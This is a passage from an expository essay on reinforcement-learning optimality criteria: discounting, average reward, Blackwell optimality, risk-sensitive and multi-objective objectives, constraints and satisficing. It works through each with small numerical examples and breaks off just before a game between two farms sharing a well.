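Under this criterion the best action often depends on how much time is left. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of a basketball player, who should try a shot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes an office robot that can go round either of two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and earns 5 at the end, and the mail loop takes 10 steps and earns 20. (The paper prints the second reward as 10, but its other figures require 20.) With ten steps left the robot should do the mail loop, but with nine left it should do the printer loop, because it couldn't finish the mail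 loop in time.

If the robot runs forever, both totals are infinite and the comparison breaks down. Discounting keeps the total finite:

$$V_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

In every ten steps, the mail loop earns 20 at the end, while the printer loop earns 5 halfway through and 5 at the end. Choosing the mail means giving up 5 at step five for an extra 15 at step ten, which is worthwhile if $15\gamma^5 > 5$, or if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.803. With a lower discount factor, the optimal robot repeats the printer loop forever and earns half as much per step as it would from the mail loop.

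The *average reward*, or *gain*, needs no discount factor:

$$g(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, V_T(\pi)$$

The printer loop has a gain of 1 and the mail loop has a gain of 2, so the mail loop ranks higher. The drawback is that a finite loss at the start never affects the gain. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, and another loses a million at the first step and earns 1 at every step after that. After a billion steps the second policy's average is about 0.999, and in the limit it is exactly 1, so the two policies rank equally.

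The problem is worse for tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if a finished task counts as an endless run of zero rewards, every policy has a gain of zero. For example, a courier that delivers the parcel would score the same as one that throws it away.

The *bias* can break such ties. It adds up how far the rewards run ahead of the policy's own long-run average, or fall behind it:

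$$b(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t - g(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. The policy that earns 1 at every step has a bias of 0, and the one that starts by losing a million has a bias of −1,000,001. Schneckenreither gives a subtler case, in which one policy's rewards alternate 2, 0, 2, 0 and the other's alternate 0, 2, 0, 2. Both have a gain of 1. The first policy's running surplus alternates between 1 and 0, and the second's between −1 and 0. Neither surplus converges, so the bias is its average over time, which is 0.5 for the first policy and −0.5 for the second. The first policy has the higher bias because its rewards come earlier.

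Sometimes even the bias is the same. If one policy earns 2 at once and then nothing, and another earns 1 at once, 1 at the next step and then nothing, both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy $\pi$ is *Blackwell optimal* if there is some $\gamma_0 < 1$ such that

$$V_\gamma(\pi) \ge V_\gamma(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \gamma \text{ from } \gamma_0 \text{ up to, but not including, } 1$$

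for every other policy $\pi'$ and every starting state. In the example, the discounted returns are 2 and $1 + \gamma$, so the first policy is better for every $\gamma$ below 1. Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

A formula that splits the discounted return into parts shows how these criteria fit together:

$$V_\gamma(\pi) = \frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + b(\pi) + e_\gamma(\pi)$$

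The last term shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the return is about 100.5025, of which 100 comes from the gain, 0.5 from the bias and 0.0025 from the remainder. As $\gamma$ gets closer to 1, the gain term outgrows the other two. A policy that is best for all $\gamma$ near 1 must therefore have the highest gain, then the highest bias among policies with that gain, and then the best remainder.

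Some goals depend on a single moment rather than on a sum of rewards. Suppose one signal plan produces queues of 2, 3 and 1 cars, and another produces 4, 1 and 0. The second has the lower total (5 against 6) and the lower final queue, but the first has the lower peak (3 against 4). A planner can express the final queue as a sum by making each step's penalty the change in the queue. For the peak, the state also needs to record the longest queue so far, and each step's penalty is the increase in that record. For the first plan, these penalties are 2, 1 and 0, which add up to the peak of 3.

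### A robot that never arrives

Discounting can also make it optimal never to finish a task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A robot moves along six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and the task ends when it reaches 5. At each step it moves one position left or right, but moving left from 0 leaves it at 0. The cost of each step is the number of the current position plus one.

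Walking from 0 to 5 costs $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting its total cost is infinite and the robot should walk. With discounting, the two costs are

$$\text{stay: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{walk: } 1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, staying has a cost of 10 and walking has a cost of 11.43, so the optimal robot stays at 0 forever. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the costs are 20 for staying and 13.11 for walking, so it walks. Multiplying both costs by $1-\gamma$ and cancelling shows that staying has the lower cost when $5\gamma^4 < 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3$. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.916, an optimal robot that starts at 0 never reaches the goal.

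The optimal action also depends on the starting position. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total to be minimized from position 2 is 10.65 if the robot finishes and 12.9 if it retreats to 0 and stays there, so it finishes. From position 1, the total is 11.59 for finishing and 11 for retreating, so it turns round. The learning algorithm would have found the exact optimum of the objective it was given, though an engineer who saw this behaviour might look for a bug in the algorithm.

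Georgiev and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. If a robot can either reach its goal or circle forever without reaching it, then for some positive step costs and some discount factor, the optimal policy under discounting never reaches the goal. They recommend using step costs that measure real quantities such as time, energy or money, and ending the sum when the robot reaches the goal.

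### Does the discount factor belong to the goal?

Whether the robot at position 0 is making a mistake depends on why the discount factor is there. Some tasks have a real reason to discount. Money earned later is worth less because of interest. Dewanto and Gallagher also mention processes that may stop at random. If a robot has a 1% chance of shutting down for good after each step, the chance that it is still running at step $t$ is $0.99^t$. Its expected total reward before the shutdown then equals the discounted return with $\gamma = 0.99$. In a case like this the discount factor is part of the task, and changing it would describe a robot with a different chance of shutting down.

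A single discount factor may still be too crude. If driving fast makes a breakdown more likely, for instance, the chance of stopping depends on the action. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about preferences. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that involve a jump. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no fixed discount factor fits them all. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied utilities are −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses their order.

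Some assumed numbers for the jumps show the problem. Suppose that heading down to the low path at once is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and that waiting one step first loses 10 on either. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever loses $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. The middle path is then worth $80 - 100 = -20$ and the high path $70 - 100 = -30$. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the high path is always worth 10 less than the middle one.

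Separate discount factors for the two paths solve the problem. With a factor of 0.5 on the high path, waiting there forever subtracts $10/0.5 = 20$, which leaves the required 50. With 0.875 on the middle path, it subtracts $10/0.125 = 80$, which leaves 0. Pitis treats these factors as part of the agent's preferences. They may exceed 1 in places, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

However, Pitis also proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms, there is a problem with a fixed discount factor whose optimal values match the true utility of the optimal policy. The fixed discount factor may give wrong values only for suboptimal policies. These errors may not matter to a designer who wants only the best policy, but they matter more to someone trying to infer a reward from people's choices between two suboptimal policies.

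In many other tasks nobody prefers early rewards, and the discount factor is used for convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call this *artificial* discounting and treat it as part of the solution method. It keeps the sums of rewards finite. It also helps algorithms that repeatedly update their estimates of each state's value, because each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less. A lower discount factor also reduces the noise in some learning algorithms, but it biases them towards the short term.

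In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to this practice for tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. In such tasks, researchers usually define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if it can be stored as a table with a separate entry for each state. Large problems need *function approximation*, in which a compact formula such as a neural network replaces the table. The formula can't represent every policy, so it may be unable to represent one that is best from every state.

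Suppose only two policies are left. From state X, the first is worth 10 and the second 8. From state Y, the first is worth 3 and the second 6. Neither is better from both states, so the usual definition gives no optimum. The designer could weight the states. The first policy is better if all the weight is on X, but the second is better if the weights are equal, with an average of 7 against 6.5. Naik and colleagues consider two natural weightings. They reject weighting states by where the agent starts, because an agent that runs for years may never return to its first state.

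The other option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The weighted average of the discounted values is then

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma(\pi, s) = \frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. The discount factor now multiplies every policy's gain by the same number, so it has no effect on the ranking. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly.

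This is a good argument against discounting a never-ending task just to keep the sums finite. It is weaker when the designer knows where the agent starts and wants rewards early, because the expected discounted return from that start ranks any set of policies. Naik and colleagues allow that a fixed weighting of states could be useful in some applications, but they regard it as an extension of the usual problem.

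Maximizing average reward can also distort a goal. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to its starting point whenever it reaches the goal and collects a bonus each time. Suppose that a slow route takes 10 steps and incurs a total penalty of 10, while a fast one takes 5 steps and incurs 12. With a bonus of 20, the slow route earns a net 1 per step and the fast one 1.6, so the robot chooses the route with the larger penalty per trip. With a bonus of 5, both routes have a negative net reward, and a robot that can idle at a penalty of 0.1 per step does better by never reaching the goal. With a bonus of 11, the robot takes the slow route, as intended. The designer therefore no longer needs a discount factor but has to tune the bonus.

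### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer who cares about the long run can still use a discounted algorithm if the discount factor is high enough. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and therefore has the highest possible gain. They prove that it exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' discounted returns is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so unless it is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many points. There are also only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, so their ranking stops changing once $\gamma$ passes the last of these points below 1.

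Below the Blackwell discount factor, raising the discount factor does not always make the agent's choices steadily more patient. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, action A earns 1 immediately. Action B earns nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so its discounted return is $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$. A is better below $\gamma = 1/4$, B between $1/4$ and $1/2$, and A again above $1/2$. A third action ties with A at $3/4$, so the Blackwell discount factor is $3/4$. Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct problems in which the better of two actions changes any number of times as $\gamma$ rises.

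Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, computed from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The bound is safe but extremely cautious. For the robot on six positions, the true value is about 0.916, while the bound differs from 1 by less than $10^{-67}$, which is too small a difference for an ordinary floating-point number to represent. They expect that tighter bounds are possible, but for now a designer who picks 0.99 for a large problem usually can't tell whether it is high enough.

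A recent use of the idea concerns language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and discount it for each token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $L$ the average length of a successful attempt, the discounted return is approximately

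$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

when $\gamma$ is close to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available, and the shortest successful attempts among the policies with that accuracy.

How close $\gamma$ has to be to 1 depends on the lengths of the answers. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens, and another is right 80% of the time after 200. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the first has the higher return, 0.81 against 0.78. At 0.999 the second does, 0.66 against 0.33. The returns are equal at about 0.99985. Ayoub and colleagues report much shorter answers on several sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy matching that of the undiscounted method. Their discount factor partly expresses their goal, because they want shorter answers, but only when accuracy doesn't suffer.

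One way to test whether the discount factor belongs to the goal is to ask how the designer would react if changing it changed the robot's behaviour. It belongs to the goal if the new behaviour would suit them because their attitude to delay had changed, or because the robot had become more likely to break down. If they would simply call one of the behaviours wrong, they already have another criterion and should judge the policy by that.

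### Adding up over chance

After the designer decides how to add up outcomes over time, each policy still has many possible returns. The expected return, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, where $R$ is the return of a single run, does not account for how the risk is spread, but several other criteria do.

A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

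$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

*Exponential utility* gives extra weight to low returns. In the form that Pitera and Stettner (2026) use in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, with $\theta$ as the risk parameter, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta R}\big]$$

A negative $\theta$ favors cautious decisions. The score is close to the expected return when $\theta$ is near zero and approaches the worst possible return as $\theta$ becomes more negative.

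*Conditional value at risk* is the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, for example the worst 10%. It can be computed as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_c \Big\{ c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - R,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

Finally, the *worst case* takes the lowest return that has any chance of happening in the simulator. (Guarding against the worst of several possible simulators is a separate matter.)

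Suppose a courier company has three plans for a delivery round. Plan A has a 90% chance of earning £100 and otherwise earns nothing. Plan B has a 99% chance of earning £80 and otherwise earns £20. Plan C always earns £60.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 90.0 | 79.4 | 60.0 | A |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.02$ | 72.0 | 78.7 | 60.0 | B |
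| Exponential utility, $\theta = -0.05$ | 44.9 | 76.5 | 60.0 | B |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | B |
| Worst case | 0.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | C |

Plan B earns an average of £74 in its worst 10% of cases, because 1% of cases earn £20 and the other 9% earn £80. The worst-case rule ranks B below C because of that 1%, and would still do so if the chance of earning £20 were one in a billion. This violates the continuity axiom for choices between gambles. Exponential utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because it ranks gambles by the expected value of a function of the return, so a designer can be cautious without giving up expected utility.

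Discounting can make a cautious robot take more risk at later steps. Suppose that at every step a robot can take a sure reward of 4 or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. With $\theta = -0.1$, the toss is worth 3.80, so the robot takes the 4. If the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards at step $t$ are multiplied by $0.9^t$, which affects the choice in the same way as multiplying $\theta$ by that factor. One step later, the toss is worth 3.91 in that step's own units, so the robot still takes the 4. At the next step it is worth 4.01, and from then on the robot always tosses the coin.

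The robot's surroundings are the same at the second step and the third. Pitera and Stettner explain that with exponential utility and discounting, the optimal policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state, whereas with expected discounted return one fixed rule is enough. They also describe results for finite problems in which the policy becomes a fixed rule after some number of steps. By then, discounting has made the remaining rewards so small that the robot is almost indifferent to risk.

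### A variance penalty that throws money away

A variance penalty is easy to understand, but it can lead to behaviour that nobody would want. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether the second is 0 or 1. With no penalty, the agent should choose 1.

If the agent always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. It could instead choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total exactly 1 every time. The mean is then 1, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The second policy wins if

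$$1 > 1.5 - 0.25\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 2$$

Always choosing 0, or copying the first reward, is never better than both of these. Tossing a coin for the second reward doesn't help either, because a toss that ignores the first reward lowers the mean and adds variance.

Above a penalty weight of 2, the best second choice therefore depends on the first reward. If the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov policy is optimal, because a Markov policy's choices depend only on the current state. If the designer adds the first reward to the state, the optimal policy is Markov again.

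Even with the extra memory, the policy isn't sensible. An agent that has just received 1 is supposed to turn down another 1. Compared with always choosing 1, its total is the same when the first reward is 0 and lower when the first reward is 1. It gives up reward to avoid an unusually high total, because variance counts outcomes above the mean in the same way as outcomes below it.

An agent that reapplies the same rule halfway through will also abandon the plan, because once it knows the first reward, no uncertainty is left and it will take the 1. The designer has to decide whether the agent applies the rule once, before the run, or again at every step. Using the average of the worst 10% of cases can also produce plans that an agent would later want to change, but this measure never ranks a plan above one that earns at least as much in every case.

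### A bet repeated many times

When gains multiply, adding up outcomes over time can favor a different decision than adding them up over chance. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters discusses a bet that is equally likely to add 50% to the amount staked or take away 40% of it. In each round, a player stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth, up to all of it.

Each round multiplies wealth by $1 + 0.5f$ or by $1 - 0.4f$. The expected multiplier, $1 + 0.05f$, is highest at $f = 1$, so a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. Starting with £100, that player has an expected wealth of about £13,150 after 100 rounds.

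Most players who do this lose nearly everything. One win and one loss multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52p left. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. The high expected wealth comes from a few players who win far more often than they lose.

Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives a different answer. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so its expected change per round is the long-run growth rate:

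$$G(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.5f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.4f)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $0.5(1 - 0.4f) = 0.4(1 + 0.5f)$, so $f = 0.25$. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by $1.125 \times 0.9 = 1.0125$ over one win and one loss. After 50 wins and 50 losses, £100 becomes about £186. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, derived the rule of maximising growth in 1956. With enough rounds, a player who follows it is almost certain to end up ahead of one who always stakes a different fixed fraction.

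The economist Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that growth rate is not the right objective for everyone who faces such bets. A strategy that almost certainly finishes ahead is not always the one a player prefers, because the player may also care how much they win or lose in the remaining cases. Suppose a player's utility is the square root of wealth. Their best stake is then 50%, whether they play one round or a thousand. With one win and one loss they break even exactly, since $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$, so their growth rate is zero. But their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £1,181, against £346 for the player who stakes a quarter. A more cautious player, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, should stake only about 12.5%.

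Peters argues against the expected utility tradition that people live through one sequence of bets and cannot collect the average over many parallel lives. This explains well why someone might refuse to stake everything. It doesn't show that the player who stakes half is making a mistake, unless we assume that everyone ought to care only about long-run growth. Samuelson's objection seems right to that extent.

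The growth argument also depends on gains multiplying. If the stake is always £1, the gains add up instead. The player makes 5p per round on average, and as long as they can cover their losses, accepting every bet is best in the long run. The same is nearly true of a large group who bet separately, stake everything and share the proceeds equally after each round. Their luck mostly cancels out, so their joint wealth grows by close to 5% per round, while each playing alone would probably be ruined.

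## Several goals and several decision-makers

The criteria for time and chance all start from one reward number per step. When a designer has several goals, the reward and the return are each a list of numbers, one for each goal, and the designer must also decide how to trade the goals off. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to generate power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. Keeping the lake high through the spring helps the farmers in summer, but it leaves less room to hold floodwater.

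### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons don't require a trade-off. A policy $\pi$ *dominates* another policy $\pi'$ if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one:

$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi') \text{ for every goal } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j(\pi) > V_j(\pi') \text{ for some goal } j$$

The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. At the road junction, signal plans A, B and C are all on the front if the goals are to keep both the mean wait and the longest wait low. The plan with a mean wait of 35 seconds and a longest wait of 125 seconds is not on the front, because A is better on both.

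To choose one policy from the front, a designer needs a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns the scores into a single number or at least a single ranking. Suppose the reservoir's operators score three policies from 0 to 10 on power and on irrigation. The turbine policy scores (10, 0), the farm policy (0, 10) and the shared policy (4, 4). None dominates another.

| Rule | Turbine (10, 0) | Farm (0, 10) | Shared (4, 4) | Best |
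|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Turbine and farm tie |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Turbine |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | Shared |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | Shared |
| Lexical order, power first | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | Turbine |

Koenig, Muise and Sanner write in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that researchers commonly assume a weighted sum. With a weight of $w$ on power and $1-w$ on irrigation, the turbine policy gets $10w$, the farm policy gets $10(1-w)$ and the shared policy gets 4. One of the first two numbers is always at least 5, so no weighted sum can select the shared policy. If the shared policy scored 6 on both goals instead of 4, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The policies that some set of weights can select make up what Hayes and colleagues call the *convex hull*. With its score of 4 on both goals, the shared policy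 is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull.

The minimum and the product both select the shared policy, because a high score on one goal cannot make up for a zero on the other. But the minimum requires a common scale. If the operators scored power out of 100, the shared policy would score (40, 4), and power would not affect the minimum in most comparisons. Rescaling one goal does not change the ranking by product, since it multiplies every policy's product by the same factor.

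A *lexical order* ranks policies by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. If power comes first and irrigation second, a policy that scores (10, 0) beats one that scores (9.99, 10). This violates the continuity axiom, because no improvement in irrigation can compensate for even a tiny loss of power. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped that axiom to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to utilities with several dimensions. A lexical order makes most sense when policies often tie on the first goal, for example when many of them have no chance of flooding the town.

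### Why weights do not set outcomes

Even when a weighted sum is suitable, operators can't tell from the weights alone how much of each goal they will get. Suppose that sending a share $x$ of the water through the turbines scores $10\sqrt{x}$ on power and $10\sqrt{1-x}$ on irrigation. With equal weights, the best share is one half, and both scores are 7.07. If the operators double the weight on power, the best share rises to 80%. The power score rises by only 26%, to 8.94, while the irrigation score falls by 37%, to 4.47.

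If the scores were $10x$ and $10(1-x)$ instead, the best policy would send all the water through the turbines whenever power had the larger weight, and none whenever irrigation did. Changing the weight on power from 0.49 to 0.51 would then reverse the policy, while changing it from 0.51 to 0.99 would not change the policy at all.

Hayes and colleagues argue that a fixed reward makes engineers take decisions that should belong to others, such as a government or farmers. In practice, an engineer chooses a penalty for floods, a reward for power and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, then trains a policy and looks at what it does. If the behaviour seems wrong, the engineer changes the numbers and tries again. The engineer has to guess what the government or the farmers want and how each number will affect the policy. The engineer usually stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be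 far from the best one available.

A wet clutch is a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. Researchers first trained a controller for one on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two goals, and some of the resulting policies were better than those in the original work.

Their alternative is to compute a set of policies that contains a best one for every plausible way of combining the goals, then let the people responsible choose by looking at the outcomes. Separate scores also make a policy easier to question. If a robot breaks a vase, a single-reward system can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. A system with separate scores can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether the estimate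 or the trade-off was wrong.

This is a strong argument when the stakes are high and the users disagree, although it does not remove the engineer's influence, because somebody still has to decide which goals to score. Hayes and colleagues describe a city that scores the total pollution from traffic and later finds from a map that the pollution is concentrated around a school. The city would need to score pollution near schools separately, because no choice from the original set would reveal the problem. Fixed weights are reasonable in some cases. For example, if every goal is an amount of something the operators buy or sell on an open market, the weights are the prices.

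### The average score and the score of the average

The three reservoir policies leave out one option, which is to toss a coin between the turbine policy and the farm policy. The expected scores are then (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. But every run still ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the minimum is 0 every time. Whether the coin beats the shared policy depends on whether the operators apply the rule before or after averaging. If $R$ is the list of returns from one run and $u$ is the scalarisation, the two possibilities are

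$$\text{score of the average: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{average score: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big]$$

When $u$ is the minimum, averaging first and then applying $u$ gives 5 for the coin and 4 for the shared policy. Applying $u$ first and then averaging gives 0 for the coin and 4 for the shared policy. When $u$ is a weighted sum, both orders give the same result.

Hayes and colleagues recommend the score of the average when people run a policy many times and care about the long run. For example, a commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days and early on others. The average score is appropriate when each run matters on its own, as for a commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival or a patient who will have a treatment only once. For the reservoir, the choice depends on whether the farms can withstand dry years. If the operators toss the coin every spring,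 the farms get no water in about half of all years. Farmers with savings might accept that in exchange for more water on average, but an orchard could die in its first dry year.

The answer also depends on what the operators count as one run. If a run lasts ten years and they alternate between the turbine policy and the farm policy, the totals are (50, 50) in every run, compared with (40, 40) for the shared policy. Alternating is then better under both methods, although the farms are still dry every other year.

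Maximising the average score can make planning harder. Under the minimum rule, if power has earned 10 and irrigation nothing, only irrigation can raise the final score, but if the totals are reversed, only power can. The best next action therefore depends on the totals so far, and the state must record them, as it had to record the first reward under a variance penalty.

The score of the average has a different problem. It can violate the independence axiom. The turbine and farm policies both have a minimum of 0, so they tie. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is as good as using the farm policy. But the coin toss scores 5 and the farm policy scores 0. Limits on averages cause a similar problem.

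### Limits on some goals

Many designers avoid choosing weights by maximising one goal and setting limits on the others. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the limits apply to expected totals:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i \text{ for every } i$$

Here $c_i$ is a cost, such as energy used, and $d_i$ is the most the designer will accept on average. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suggests that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies the idea to language models by maximising one quality of their answers while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

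*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example in which a limit of this kind reverses a preference. With invented numbers, the example is a robot taxi that makes two trips. A fast trip saves one minute and goes one unit over the energy budget. A slow trip saves no time and leaves one unit unused. The taxi should save as much time as possible while staying within budget on average.

| Plan | Minutes saved | Energy left over |
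|---|---|---|
| Two fast trips | 2 | −2 |
| One fast, one slow | 1 | 0 |
| Two slow trips | 0 | 2 |

Let gamble A be a coin toss between "one fast trip and one slow trip" and "two slow trips". On average, A saves half a minute and leaves one unit of energy. Option B, two fast trips for certain, is over budget, so the rule ranks A above B.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the taxi will have to make two slow trips whichever option the designer picks. On average, A then saves a quarter of a minute and leaves 1.5 units, while B saves one minute and leaves zero. Zero is within budget, so the rule now ranks B above A. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

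Bowling and colleagues conclude only that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal. Whether the problem lies with the limit or the axiom seems to depend on what the average represents. If a thousand taxis share one energy supply, sending half on fast trips and half on slow ones keeps the fleet within that supply. The 50% is then a share of the fleet, and the outcome that matters is the fleet's total. The axiom is about gambles, so it doesn't conflict with this plan.

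For a single taxi with its own battery, the axiom seems right. If the taxi runs out of charge on its second fast trip, it can't use the energy it would have saved had the coin landed the other way. The designer has probably limited the wrong quantity, and should limit energy use in every run or the chance of running out. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each run that goes over budget satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Minimising the chance of going over budget, and using time saved only to break ties, violates continuity but still satisfies independence.

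Replacing the limit with a weight does not solve the problem either. If each unit of leftover energy is worth $\lambda$ minutes, a fast trip is worth $1-\lambda$ and a slow one $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the best plan is two fast trips, which is over budget. Above 0.5, it is two slow trips, which saves no time. At 0.5 all the plans tie, including the over-budget one, so no weight makes "one fast, one slow" the only best plan. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the weight could easily alternate between the two extremes. Agnihotri reports that penalty methods often oscillate in practice or violate the limits.

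### Aiming for good enough

A designer can also set a target for each goal instead of maximising any of them. In the 1950s Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for deciding what would be good enough and then taking the first option found that meets that standard. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. Simon argued mainly that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option.

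Sometimes no best option exists. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that when the planner cannot fully observe the state, the plan with the highest chance of reaching the goal may be infinitely long. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of closing a valve at each attempt but cannot check whether it has succeeded. Two attempts give a 99% chance of success, three give 99.9%, and each further attempt raises the chance. If a 95% chance is enough, the robot can stop after two attempts.

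Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this idea to several goals. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, which contains all the acceptable combinations of expected totals. An instruction to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most €1 each, becomes

$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\}$$

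where $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the total cost. Buying twelve is as wrong as buying eight, so the number of fruit is not something to maximise.

The algorithm needs the simulator's exact probabilities and a finite task in which no state occurs twice. It first computes the expected totals of a few reference policies from every state. Mixing these policies can achieve any total in between. At each step, the algorithm gives every candidate action its own target, so that the targets average to a point in the original set. It then does the same for the possible next states.

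Suppose the agent must buy ten items on average. It would like to visit a market, but the lowest expected total it can achieve from there is 12. The highest it can achieve from a shop is 7. If it goes to the market with probability 0.6 and to the shop otherwise, the expected total is $0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 7 = 10$. This guarantees only the average. The agent might buy 12 or 7 items in every run and never buy ten, which is the same weakness as in the reservoir's coin toss. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variation between runs small.

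Many policies usually meet the target, so the designer can choose among them to make the agent more cautious. For example, the agent can favour actions close to those of a default policy, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these measures of caution too. They prefer to choose partly at random because, they argue, a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

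A minimum standard alone does not exclude extreme behaviour. If the agent must earn at least 50, a policy that earns 1,000 by extreme means also qualifies. An upper limit on earnings would exclude that policy. One could still describe an aspiration as something to maximise, by scoring every policy that meets it 1 and every other policy 0. But very many policies would then tie for first place, so the rule for choosing among them would determine most of the behaviour.

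### When others are deciding too

So far, all the goals have belonged to one designer. When several decision-makers have their own goals, each one's best action may depend on what the others do. Suppose two farms, North and South, draw water from the same well, and each can either save water or pump freely. The table shows their profits, with North's first.

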